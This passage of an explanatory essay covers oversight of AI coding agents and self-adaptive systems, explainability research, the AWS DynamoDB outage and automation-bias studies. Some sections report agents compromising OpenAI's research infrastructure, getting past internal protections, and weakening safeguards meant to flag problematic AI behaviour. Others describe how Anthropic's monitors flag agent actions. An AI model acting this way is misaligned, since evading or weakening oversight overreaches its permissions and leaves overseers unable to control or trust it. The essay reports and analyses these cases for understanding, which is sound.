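| Monitoring | Blocked payments are back to normal | Error counts before and after | Hears about it if they aren't |
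| Rollback | Restore the previous version if errors rise | A record of what it restored | Repairs the damaged data |

In *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education*, Martin and Schwander (2026) present a process that covers the middle of this path, developed for a course at a Swiss university. Each phase produces a document that is kept in the project's files for the next phase to use. The AI agent writes no code until there is a specification of the intended behaviour, scope, acceptance criteria and planned tests. The design phase then divides the work into tasks, and in development the agent writes tests first and then code that passes them. If validation fails, the work can return to an earlier phase. The agent deploys only where somebody has authorised it to. It needs no approval for individual actions within a phase, but people keep control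 by reading and correcting the documents between phases.

That control depends on somebody reading what the agent produces. Of the 34 students on the course, 13 completed a survey, and all 13 agreed that the specification step had made them refine the requirements before the agent began. But 11 also described adopting code they didn't fully understand, which they blamed on tiredness in long sessions, time pressure and features beyond their skills. Most were confident, with reservations, that the code was correct because they had run tests and tried the program out. Twelve of the 13 called themselves beginners or said they had only basic programming knowledge. Professionals would presumably understand more of the code, but they also get tired and run short of time.

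Deployment is harder when the software being repaired is itself an agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search. Because an update could arrive while those agents were halfway through a job, the team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

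Once the change is in service, the system has to judge whether a rise in errors is meaningful. The website Halfbuilt describes a pipeline that compares the count of each type of error with its recent average before calling a coding agent. It uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate. If an error normally occurs four times an hour, chance alone will produce seven or more in about 11 per cent of hours, and ten or more in only 0.8 per cent. Even with a threshold of ten, a shop that tracked 100 such types of error would see about 20 false alarms a day. The pipeline therefore also requires a causal link between the errors and the recent change. This requirement keeps the coding agent from proposing a repair whenever a payment provider has an outage.

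Unlike returning a rented server, rolling back a code change can leave lasting effects, because rollback restores only the code. The orders that the checkout page saved in cents are still in the database, and the customers it turned away may have bought elsewhere. If the repair also rewrote the stored amounts, the old version will read data in a format it wasn't built for.

Today's agents can diagnose production incidents and propose fixes, but they start each session from scratch, as SIGOPS's *The Long Game* points out. If the same failure recurs, a new agent has to find the cause again. The post presents early work on an operator agent that remembers earlier incidents. Such a memory would save time, but it would also preserve any wrong diagnosis that nobody had corrected.

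### How one mistake gets through every step

The repair in the table is wrong because the new code divides yen amounts by 100. The shop also sells to Japan, and since the yen has no smaller unit, the checkout page still records a 3,000-yen order as 3,000. A thief who spends 300,000 yen now looks like a customer who spends 3,000. The number of blocked payments returns to normal, so the monitoring step reports success, and nobody notices the missed fraud until cardholders complain weeks later.

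The mistake began in the diagnosis, where the agent looked at orders in euros and concluded that amounts were in cents. The specification applied this to all orders. The code followed the specification, the tests tried three amounts in euros, and the reviewing agent confirmed that the code matched the specification. Each later agent worked correctly from what it was given. Uncertainty can also be lost between documents, so that "amounts seem to be in cents" in a triage summary becomes a firm requirement two documents later.

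This is why tests that an agent writes for its own code give almost no evidence that it understood the request. Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten, and tests written from a separate reading would catch nine out of ten of the resulting faults. Then 1 per cent of all changes go into service with such a fault. If the agent instead writes the tests from its own misreading, they pass the faulty code, and the figure is 10 per cent. Such tests still catch slips, like a missing bracket or a crash on an empty order, so they are fair evidence that the code does what the agent meant. Writing the tests before the code, as the Swiss students did, stops an agent from fitting the tests to the code, but both still come from the same reading of the request.

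Better evidence comes from something the agent didn't produce. The shop could run the new code on last month's real orders, including the Japanese ones, and compare the amounts with the bank's records. LaunchDarkly's validator is partly independent of the triage agent because it checks the original alert, so it can catch details that the agent's summary left out. But if both agents run on the same language model, they may well misread the alert in the same way.

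Independent tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for measuring coding agents, and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If a benchmark that many people have examined contains so many faulty tasks, a shop should expect some faults in tests it wrote quickly.

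Using several agents in a row also makes it harder to find where a mistake began. Users of Anthropic's research assistant complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Ge and colleagues report that, until the team recorded each step, it couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or run into failing tools. Martin and Schwander describe a related problem in teams. One developer agrees on a change with her agent, but her colleagues' agents never receive the update and keep building to the old decision.

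Human review is the last check before release, and it is weakening. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Some teams have responded by reviewing less. Arize's *Inside Cursor's agent factory* repeats an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of pull requests in the ecosystem of Cursor, the coding tool on which LaunchDarkly built its agents, now merge without human review. In response, Cursor has agents demonstrate a change in a realistic environment, so that a reviewer can look at the behaviour first and then decide whether to examine the code more closely. This saves time, but a demonstration with orders in euros would not have exposed the fault with the yen.

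The estimate comes from a vendor's blog, and there is little better evidence. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agent systems and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from real engineering work or long periods of operation was more limited. Testing had received the most research and requirements the least. The shop's repair went wrong at the requirements, so more work on testing code against a specification would not have helped.

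### Agents in OpenAI's research systems

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company responded after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments, and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

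The automated decision was what to do next with the available tools, which any agent decides many times in a task. OpenAI describes the repairs in more detail than the failure. Judging by those repairs, the systems lacked a boundary that the agents could not cross and monitoring that covered everything they did. No customer used these systems, but OpenAI's researchers did, and training activity fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work inside the new limits.

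On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and confined it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for training runs on models of that class fell by another 59 per cent, but growth in runs on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that researchers moved their work to models without the restriction. A company that restricts one agent therefore has to check which others take over the work, and under what controls.

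In October, OpenAI reported a smaller case that is more directly relevant to the lifecycle, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). An ordinary test suite may well pass such a change, since the software still does its job. Monitoring doesn't help either, because a less sensitive alarm goes off less often, which looks like an improvement. Code that monitors the agents should therefore be kept out of their reach, as Exo's execution history is.

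IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports figures that Anthropic has published on how it monitors its own AI agents (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). One monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 that month. A second monitor reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reviews roughly 50 of the most serious. People therefore see very few of the agents' actions, and the figures don't include harmful actions that both monitors missed.

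### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Agents took on longer jobs during 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold, and more than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

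At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code. The Next Web puts the share at 80 per cent and The Decoder at over 90. Either figure says little about how fast the company gets new models finished, because writing code is only one step. The Next Web mentions Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain when one part of a process speeds up. If a part that takes a share p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

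1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

times faster. If coding takes 60 per cent of the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of only 2.2, and most of the remaining time goes on steps such as review.

An outside estimate of the overall pace is similar. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually close access to the company. Readers can't check how METR arrived at the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

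The share of code also doesn't show who decides what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that work at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. The share was under 1 per cent in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

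Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the result would be too high, and the second model might not correct the error. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be explained by this error alone, but the exact share is less reliable.

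OpenAI publishes success rates by type of task. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) updates the September figures, and EconoTimes reports the main results.

| Task given to an agent | Completed without human help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (23% in March) | October |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (13% in March) | October |
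| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | 1 August–18 October |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | 1 August–18 October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success since March doesn't measure capability alone. If researchers learned to stop delegating unsuitable tasks, success would rise even with the same model. The September report also says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one intervention, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

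A small open project in China found a similar division. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7.4-billion-parameter language model whose developers each directed groups of agents from data preparation to release. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment. The evidence is weak because only nine people rated the workflow and they had built it themselves, though it would be odd for them to understate the agents' role only in design.

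One of the project's experiments suggests why design is different. The developers compared six ways of arranging the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it takes into account. The lowest prediction error was 1.92, but they chose an arrangement with an error of 1.93 that ran slightly faster. An agent can run six training jobs and tabulate the results, but deciding which six to try, and whether a slight gain in speed justifies 0.01 more error, requires a view of what the model is for. The shop's owner faced the same kind of choice between a seventh server and pages without pictures.

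Agents don't always succeed at tasks that are easy to check. Code that serves a model is fairly easy to check, since it either returns answers quickly enough or doesn't, yet it has the lowest success rate in OpenAI's list. The name of a step doesn't predict success either. "Deployment" got a high rating in the Chinese project, while OpenAI's agents mostly failed at writing serving code, which many engineers would also call deployment. Putting a finished model into service with tested scripts is a different task from writing the software that runs it.

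Autonomy is therefore better judged for each task than for the lifecycle as a whole. Suppose a repair needs five steps that fail independently, and an agent completes four of them 79 per cent of the time each and the other only 25 per cent. Without human help, the repair succeeds in 0.79⁴ × 0.25, or about 10 per cent of cases. If a person takes over the weak step and always gets it right, success rises to 39 per cent. The same person might add much less by glancing at all five steps. The shop's owner would do best to find her weak step, and the earlier problem with the yen gives her reason to start with the specification.

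## Why self-optimising systems are hard to understand, and what explanations recover

To take over the weak step in an automated repair, or judge whether a reconfiguration was sensible, a person has to work out what the system did and why. Four things can make that hard. The system may follow a learned rule that nobody wrote. The rule may change after people have got used to it. Several control loops may interact. The system may also trade one goal against another according to weights that few people see. An explanation that helps with one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

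### Learned rules and hidden weights

A system might use reinforcement learning to decide when to add a server. If it stores what it has learned in a table, an engineer can find the row for "heavy traffic, four servers" and read the value of each action. Tables only work for a limited number of situations, so newer systems often use a neural network, which can also handle situations that don't exactly match earlier ones. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) consider it practically impossible for a person to trace a particular decision back to the network's parameters.

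Watching the system from outside doesn't show what it is responding to. If the online shop's system adds a server every Friday at six, it may be responding to the load, the hour, or a promotion that ran every Friday during training. The owner can't tell which until the promotion moves to Tuesday.

Hidden weights cause trouble even when the formula is short and public. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, use a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which the software learns to move bikes between five stations. Its reward after each step is

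reward = −100 × (shortage of bikes) − 0.01 × (bikes moved).

One missing bike therefore counts as much as 10,000 bikes moved. Since the software can move at most ten at a time, the penalty for moving them will hardly ever affect its choice. A manager might describe the same goal as "avoid shortages without moving bikes needlessly", but a listener couldn't work out the ratio from that description.

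### When the rule changes after people have learned it

Suppose the shop's owner has noticed over several months that her fraud model blocks too many large orders from Norway. She checks each one it blocks and usually releases it. The model then retrains overnight, and the next week it accepts a Norwegian order identical in every recorded detail to one it blocked the week before. She can't tell whether retraining has corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one.

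Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term update opacity for cases where even an expert can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. His example is a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses from the software. The doctor could also get different diagnoses on a single day by working at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

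Adding training data can lower a model's accuracy, so the newer answer isn't always better. An update also makes people's knowledge of the old version less useful. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a model. People and model together performed much worse after an update, and recovered only as the users learned how the new version behaved.

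Developers can measure part of this risk with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old fraud model was right on 900 of 1,000 orders and the new one is right on 930, including 840 of those 900. The compatibility score is 840/900, or about 93 per cent. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but the model now fails on 60 orders where the owner had good reason to trust it. It is also right on 90 orders where it used to be wrong, and if she has learned to overrule it on those, her corrections now cause errors. The score doesn't include these 90 orders, so her old habits could still cause errors even if compatibility were 100 per cent.

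Most methods of explaining a model describe only its current version. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare two versions on two real cases, and "update cards" that tell users how a model's performance, training data and known limits have changed. He acknowledges that the comparisons would be approximations and may falsely reassure people. He adds that the cards would describe the model in general, so they might not help with a particular patient, and that nobody could keep them up to date for a model that changes every other day.

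In a later analysis, *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that telling users about every change would overload them. They also describe how information about a change can fail to help a doctor. The developers may have kept no usable record of it, the record may be out of her reach during acute care, or she may find it too technical or too detailed to use. They propose disclosing a change only when it passes a threshold of relevance for a given group of users. Many changes that need no new legal approval would pass, because they still affect how far a doctor should rely on the system. But somebody has to set the thresholds, and a series of small changes could each stay below them and add up to a large one. A sensible rule would compare each new version with the last one the user was told about.

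One objection is that human experts also change their advice without explaining why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that one model may influence millions of decisions. He grants that people can cause the same confusion, as when guidance on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic and doctors came to distrust it.

### How interacting loops prolonged an outage at AWS

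Engineers may understand every rule in a system and still fail to foresee how the rules will interact. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a major outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to automation that followed ordinary written rules.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, so it automated the work. A program called the Planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently from separate locations. In MAPE-K terms, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the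 Enactors execute.

Just before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. At the same moment, the faster Enactor was deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that had just come back into use, so DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any server.

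| Automated step | Why it made sense alone | What it did that night |
|---|---|---|
| The Planner keeps writing new plans | Capacity and faults change all the time | Made the slow Enactor's plan many generations old |
| Three Enactors work independently | Updates continue if one location fails | Let two of them apply different plans at once |
| Each Enactor checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer | It normally finishes quickly | Relied on a result that was no longer true |
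| A clean-up deletes very old plans | Old plans are normally out of use | Deleted the plan in use |

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. They identified DNS as the source within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the start. The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours because other control loops had reacted to the gap.

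EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a program that must regularly check in with every physical machine it manages. Those checks needed the DynamoDB database, so they failed while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-register a very large number of machines. Each attempt took so long that it expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected hosts, which cleared the queues.

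New servers could then start, but a backlog in another system delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks marked some healthy load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic, as faulty. The checks took them out of service, returned them when the next check passed, and took them out again. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy machines came back into use.

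An accurate explanation of each automated step would not have alerted anyone to the danger, which came from the steps combining with an unusual delay. The clean-up deleted a plan because it was old, and the health check removed a machine because it had failed a test. People recovered the service largely by having the automation do less. Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail, which works even if nobody yet understands why the checks are failing.

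### Agents as first responders

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects worse reliability incidents once companies use AI agents to run their operations. He is responding to the engineer Boris Tane, who argues that agents can already do most on-call work. Tane wants agents to sort the alerts, investigate, fix what they can and page a person only for genuinely new problems, with the evidence already assembled. Tane doubts that most teams will do this, but he has founded a company on the idea.

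Hochstein agrees that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries that the complexity this requires also makes their behaviour hard to predict. The requirement comes from Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. He points to the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected. Everyone would think it unreasonable for a colleague to exploit unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish a job. He thinks more capable models will be even harder to predict, because they won't necessarily become more like people.

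In the incident he fears, the agents meet a problem they can't solve and, instead of paging someone, attempt a repair, make things worse and try again. The person who finally arrives has to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agents, and everything their repairs have changed, and may also have to stop them from changing more.

Tane and Hochstein could both be right. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, 99 that take an hour to fix and one that takes four. With agents, the 99 take ten minutes each and the other takes 14 hours. The average repair time falls from 62 minutes to 18, but the longest repair takes three and a half times as long. Tane's plan depends on agents calling for help before they act on a wrong diagnosis, and neither man offers data on how often agents do this.

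The AWS outage supports Hochstein's concern about automation in general, but it also shows that written rules can cause such an incident without any agents. Agents would change the investigation. AWS's engineers could find the exact flaw in the Enactors' timing and start removing it. If an agent's repair failed, engineers might be able to read everything it did and still not know whether it would do the same next time.

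### Splitting a decision into its goals

Several methods try to recover the reasons for an adaptation decision. Reward decomposition deals with the hidden trade-offs. Instead of learning one value for each action, the system learns a separate value for each goal, and picks the action with the highest sum. The tool that Metzger and colleagues developed, called XRL-DINE, displays these parts on a dashboard. To make them comparable, it subtracts the value of the worst action under each goal:

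contribution of goal i to action a = Qᵢ(s, a) − the lowest Qᵢ(s, b) over all actions b.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total future reward under goal i if it takes action a in situation s. The following figures are invented for the online shop, but they follow the pattern of a decision that Metzger and colleagues analysed on SWIM, the simulated web application.

| Action | Customer satisfaction | Revenue | Running costs | Sum |
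|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Add a server | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Remove a server | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The system changes nothing. Running costs decide the outcome, although satisfaction contributes most to that choice. Without the column for running costs, adding a server would win by 8 to 7. If the owner would rather pay for the server and earn more, she now knows which weight to change. On SWIM, the software had responded to rising traffic by cutting the optional content that earns money, while the part responsible for revenue kept favouring an extra server.

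The dashboard can't show whether the values are correct. If the network underestimates how much a new server will help customers, the table will show a 5 where it should show an 8. The figures are also harder to interpret because a new server takes a while to start, whereas cutting content helps at once. The method needs a learner that stores a value for each action, which some newer kinds don't, and it explains only one learner at a time. It would not have helped with the Enactors at AWS.

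### What would have changed the choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have chosen differently. With the shop's original figures, the explanation might be: "The system rented a seventh server because there were 400 requests a second. At 350, it would have rented six." This is easy to understand without knowing how the software works internally.

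Real systems rarely produce anything this tidy. Gajcin and colleagues built a software library, EARL, and used it to compare four ways of finding counterfactuals for the bike-sharing scheme, where the software uses 38 measurements. They selected 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a great deal, and every method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Physically possible | Measurements changed |
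|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL generates an artificial situation directly, which is fast, but 18 per cent of its results broke a physical constraint, such as the number of bikes a station can hold. The three versions of RACCER search only situations that the simulated scheme can reach, so their results are always possible, but the search takes from half a minute to three minutes.

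The last column shows the more serious problem. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 measurements, and the others changed between 21 and 27. It is true but almost useless to explain that the software would have chosen differently if 22 readings had been different. The test was also lenient, because it accepted any different action, even moving seven bikes instead of eight between the same two stations. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, which they name as the main gap in their work.

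Another method shows people how the software might have avoided a failure by acting differently. *ACTER* (2024) tested this on simulated motorway driving and on a simulated farm where the software waters a tomato plant. It found an alternative series of actions for 89 per cent of the collisions, and these would have worked under varied traffic with an average probability of 0.85. On the farm it found an alternative for every dead plant, but the average probability of these working under varied conditions was 0.0. More water on Monday would have saved the plant in that week's weather, but the explanation gives no reason to water more next week.

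### Simpler models and written accounts

Engineers can also train a simple model to imitate a complicated one and study the simple model instead. Li and colleagues suggest decision trees for this, since a person can follow a tree from question to question. But an imitation that agrees with the original in 95 per cent of cases gives the wrong reason or the wrong answer in the rest, and a supervisor is most likely to want an explanation for an unusual case.

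A related technique, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one setting, such as a robot's speed. It is computed by fixing the speed at one value in every recorded situation, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other speeds. In *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization*, Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues apply it to a rescue robot whose neural network predicts whether the robot will recognise obstacles reliably enough. On average, the predicted chance of success drops sharply above four metres a second, but in some situations it is close to zero at any speed. In those situations, a supervisor who knew only the average would slow the robot down, when sending it another way might be better.

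Negri and colleagues built these summaries mainly to help the software's planner find good configurations with less searching. They regard making things easier for people to understand as a welcome side effect. An explanation that is good enough to guide a search can still be the wrong one to give a supervisor.

Language models can turn this material into ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues note that the models can also suggest comparisons, such as a picture of a day's sales of plastic bottles piled up beside the Eiffel Tower, and answer follow-up questions. Dashboards don't offer that kind of conversation, and Metzger and colleagues name it as a possible improvement to theirs.

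A written explanation will be equally fluent whether or not it matches what the system computed. If a language model writes that the shop added a server because it expected a surge, the owner can trust that reason only as far as the forecast in the log supports it. Li and colleagues propose giving the model intermediate results from the running system to make its explanations more accurate. The owner could go further and require a logged measurement for every reason, which would let her check the explanation but give her more to read.

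### Whether explanations make people more accurate

Trust in a system is justified only if people rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong. People often defend transparency because it creates trust, but an explanation that makes them more confident in both cases doesn't make their trust more justified.

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The participants studied 21 steps of SWIM's behaviour on the dashboard and answered eight multiple-choice questions, such as which goal the software was pursuing. They answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with the 21 per cent expected from random guessing. A third of them got every question right.

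That is encouraging, but guessing is a weak comparison. The participants had also read a description of the goals, the possible actions and their typical effects, so common sense alone might have beaten 21 per cent. The researchers didn't include a group without the dashboard because they thought it would have no realistic chance. Two of the questions about why the software had preferred one action to another were among the hardest, with 61 and 63 per cent correct, and a supervisor would need to answer questions like these. The study didn't measure confidence.

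Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) improved the design in the later version of their study. They divided 73 engineers into one group with the dashboard and one without, and asked them how confident they were in their answers. This makes it possible to separate what the dashboard adds from what engineers can work out for themselves, and to check whether confidence rises with accuracy.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out a learning system's goal from different kinds of explanation. Users of two of the methods rated their own understanding similarly, but their accuracy differed by 20 per cent at every level of the ratings. With the better method, people who felt surer of an answer were also more often right. Confidence can therefore help identify the more reliable answers from one tool, but it is a poor way to choose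 between tools, and a company that buys the dashboard its staff find clearest could end up with the worse one.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Six of eight people who could query an agent's behaviour adjusted their confidence justifiably, often lowering it when they saw something that contradicted their theory. Some others raised theirs needlessly because of confirmation bias. In a comparison group that watched selected video clips, four of five also adjusted sensibly, but they lost confidence because the clips hadn't helped them. The groups are too small to compare, but the study suggests that a good explanation may reduce trust.

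Hatherley cites findings that some methods generate reassuring explanations even for untrained models, and that adding an explanation sometimes gives worse results than using the model alone. In two experiments reported by Harvard's engineering school, people who always received a recommendation with an explanation made less accurate decisions than people for whom a learning system adapted the support to improve their accuracy. An explained recommendation may discourage people from thinking the case through, which can lead to automation bias.

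Explanations also take time. The engineers in the first XRL-DINE study spent an average of 77 seconds on each question. They gave 0.67 correct answers per minute, so each correct answer took about a minute and a half, not the just over two thirds of a minute that Metzger and colleagues report. If the shop's system makes a decision every minute, it makes 1,440 a day, and an engineer who spent 77 seconds on each would need almost 31 hours.

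The owner therefore needs a filter. If it picked out 5 per cent of decisions, she could review them in about an hour and a half. XRL-DINE can select moments when the best action is uncertain, or when the reward for one goal reaches a high or low point. Uncertainty is a useful signal in some systems but misleading in others. In the motorway test of *ACTER*, changing an action chosen under uncertainty avoided the collision in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for actions chosen with certainty. On the farm, a filter that showed only uncertain decisions would have hidden the ones that killed the tomatoes, because changing an uncertain action never saved the plant, while changing one chosen with certainty did so in 90 per cent of cases.

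## How well people review automated decisions as automation rises

Cutting 1,440 decisions a day to 72 makes the list short enough for the shop's owner to review, but she still has to notice which decisions are wrong. Researchers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before coding agents existed, asking whether people can catch such errors and whether they get worse at it as the software improves.

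### Bainbridge's prediction

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge made the classic argument that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may no longer be proficient. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that, and since something has probably gone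 wrong, the job needs more skill than usual.

Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

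Bainbridge also argued that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Even an attentive operator can't check those decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether they look acceptable.

She suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by training on a simulator, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Software companies are now in much the same position, because most of the engineers who review agents' code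 learned their trade by writing code.

This argument rested on examples and earlier research, and it still holds up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited it three decades later with case studies from three fields. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same problems persisted and cloud computing had added new ones.

### Eighteen experiments on failure and recovery

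A 2014 meta-analysis tested the prediction statistically by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when software gets more authority over one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, or takes over a later one. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis used only rank orders. A correlation of +1 means results always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means they always fell.

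| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other three results fit Bainbridge's prediction.

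The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared software that only analyses a situation with software that also selects the action. At the online shop, the first would be a dashboard that reports doubled traffic, and the second a planner that proposes seven servers. The correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. The resulting advice was to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

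That advice has become influential, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the original 18, also only partly fits the advice. In that study, operators recovered worse from a failure when software had been carrying out the actions, but they were more aware of the situation when software made the decisions.

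Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect's predictions on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator, and didn't find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues published a five-point critique of that conclusion. *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answers each point and keeps the sceptical conclusion. The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for novices in laboratory tasks but still in dispute for experts in complex work. The engineers who repaired AWS's outage were closer to the experts.

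Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, is part of what goes wrong in such experiments. Under EU law on high-risk AI, human overseers are also expected to guard against it. It leads to errors of omission, such as an engineer ignoring a slow website because no alert has fired, and errors of commission, such as a fraud expert at JD.com accepting a wrong result from the model. People can make these errors without being lazy. If software is right 99 times in 100, checking any one answer is usually a waste of time, and a person with other work to do will learn to skip it.

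### One dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents have made reviewing automated decisions an everyday task. Claude Code, for instance, used to ask users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review such actions.

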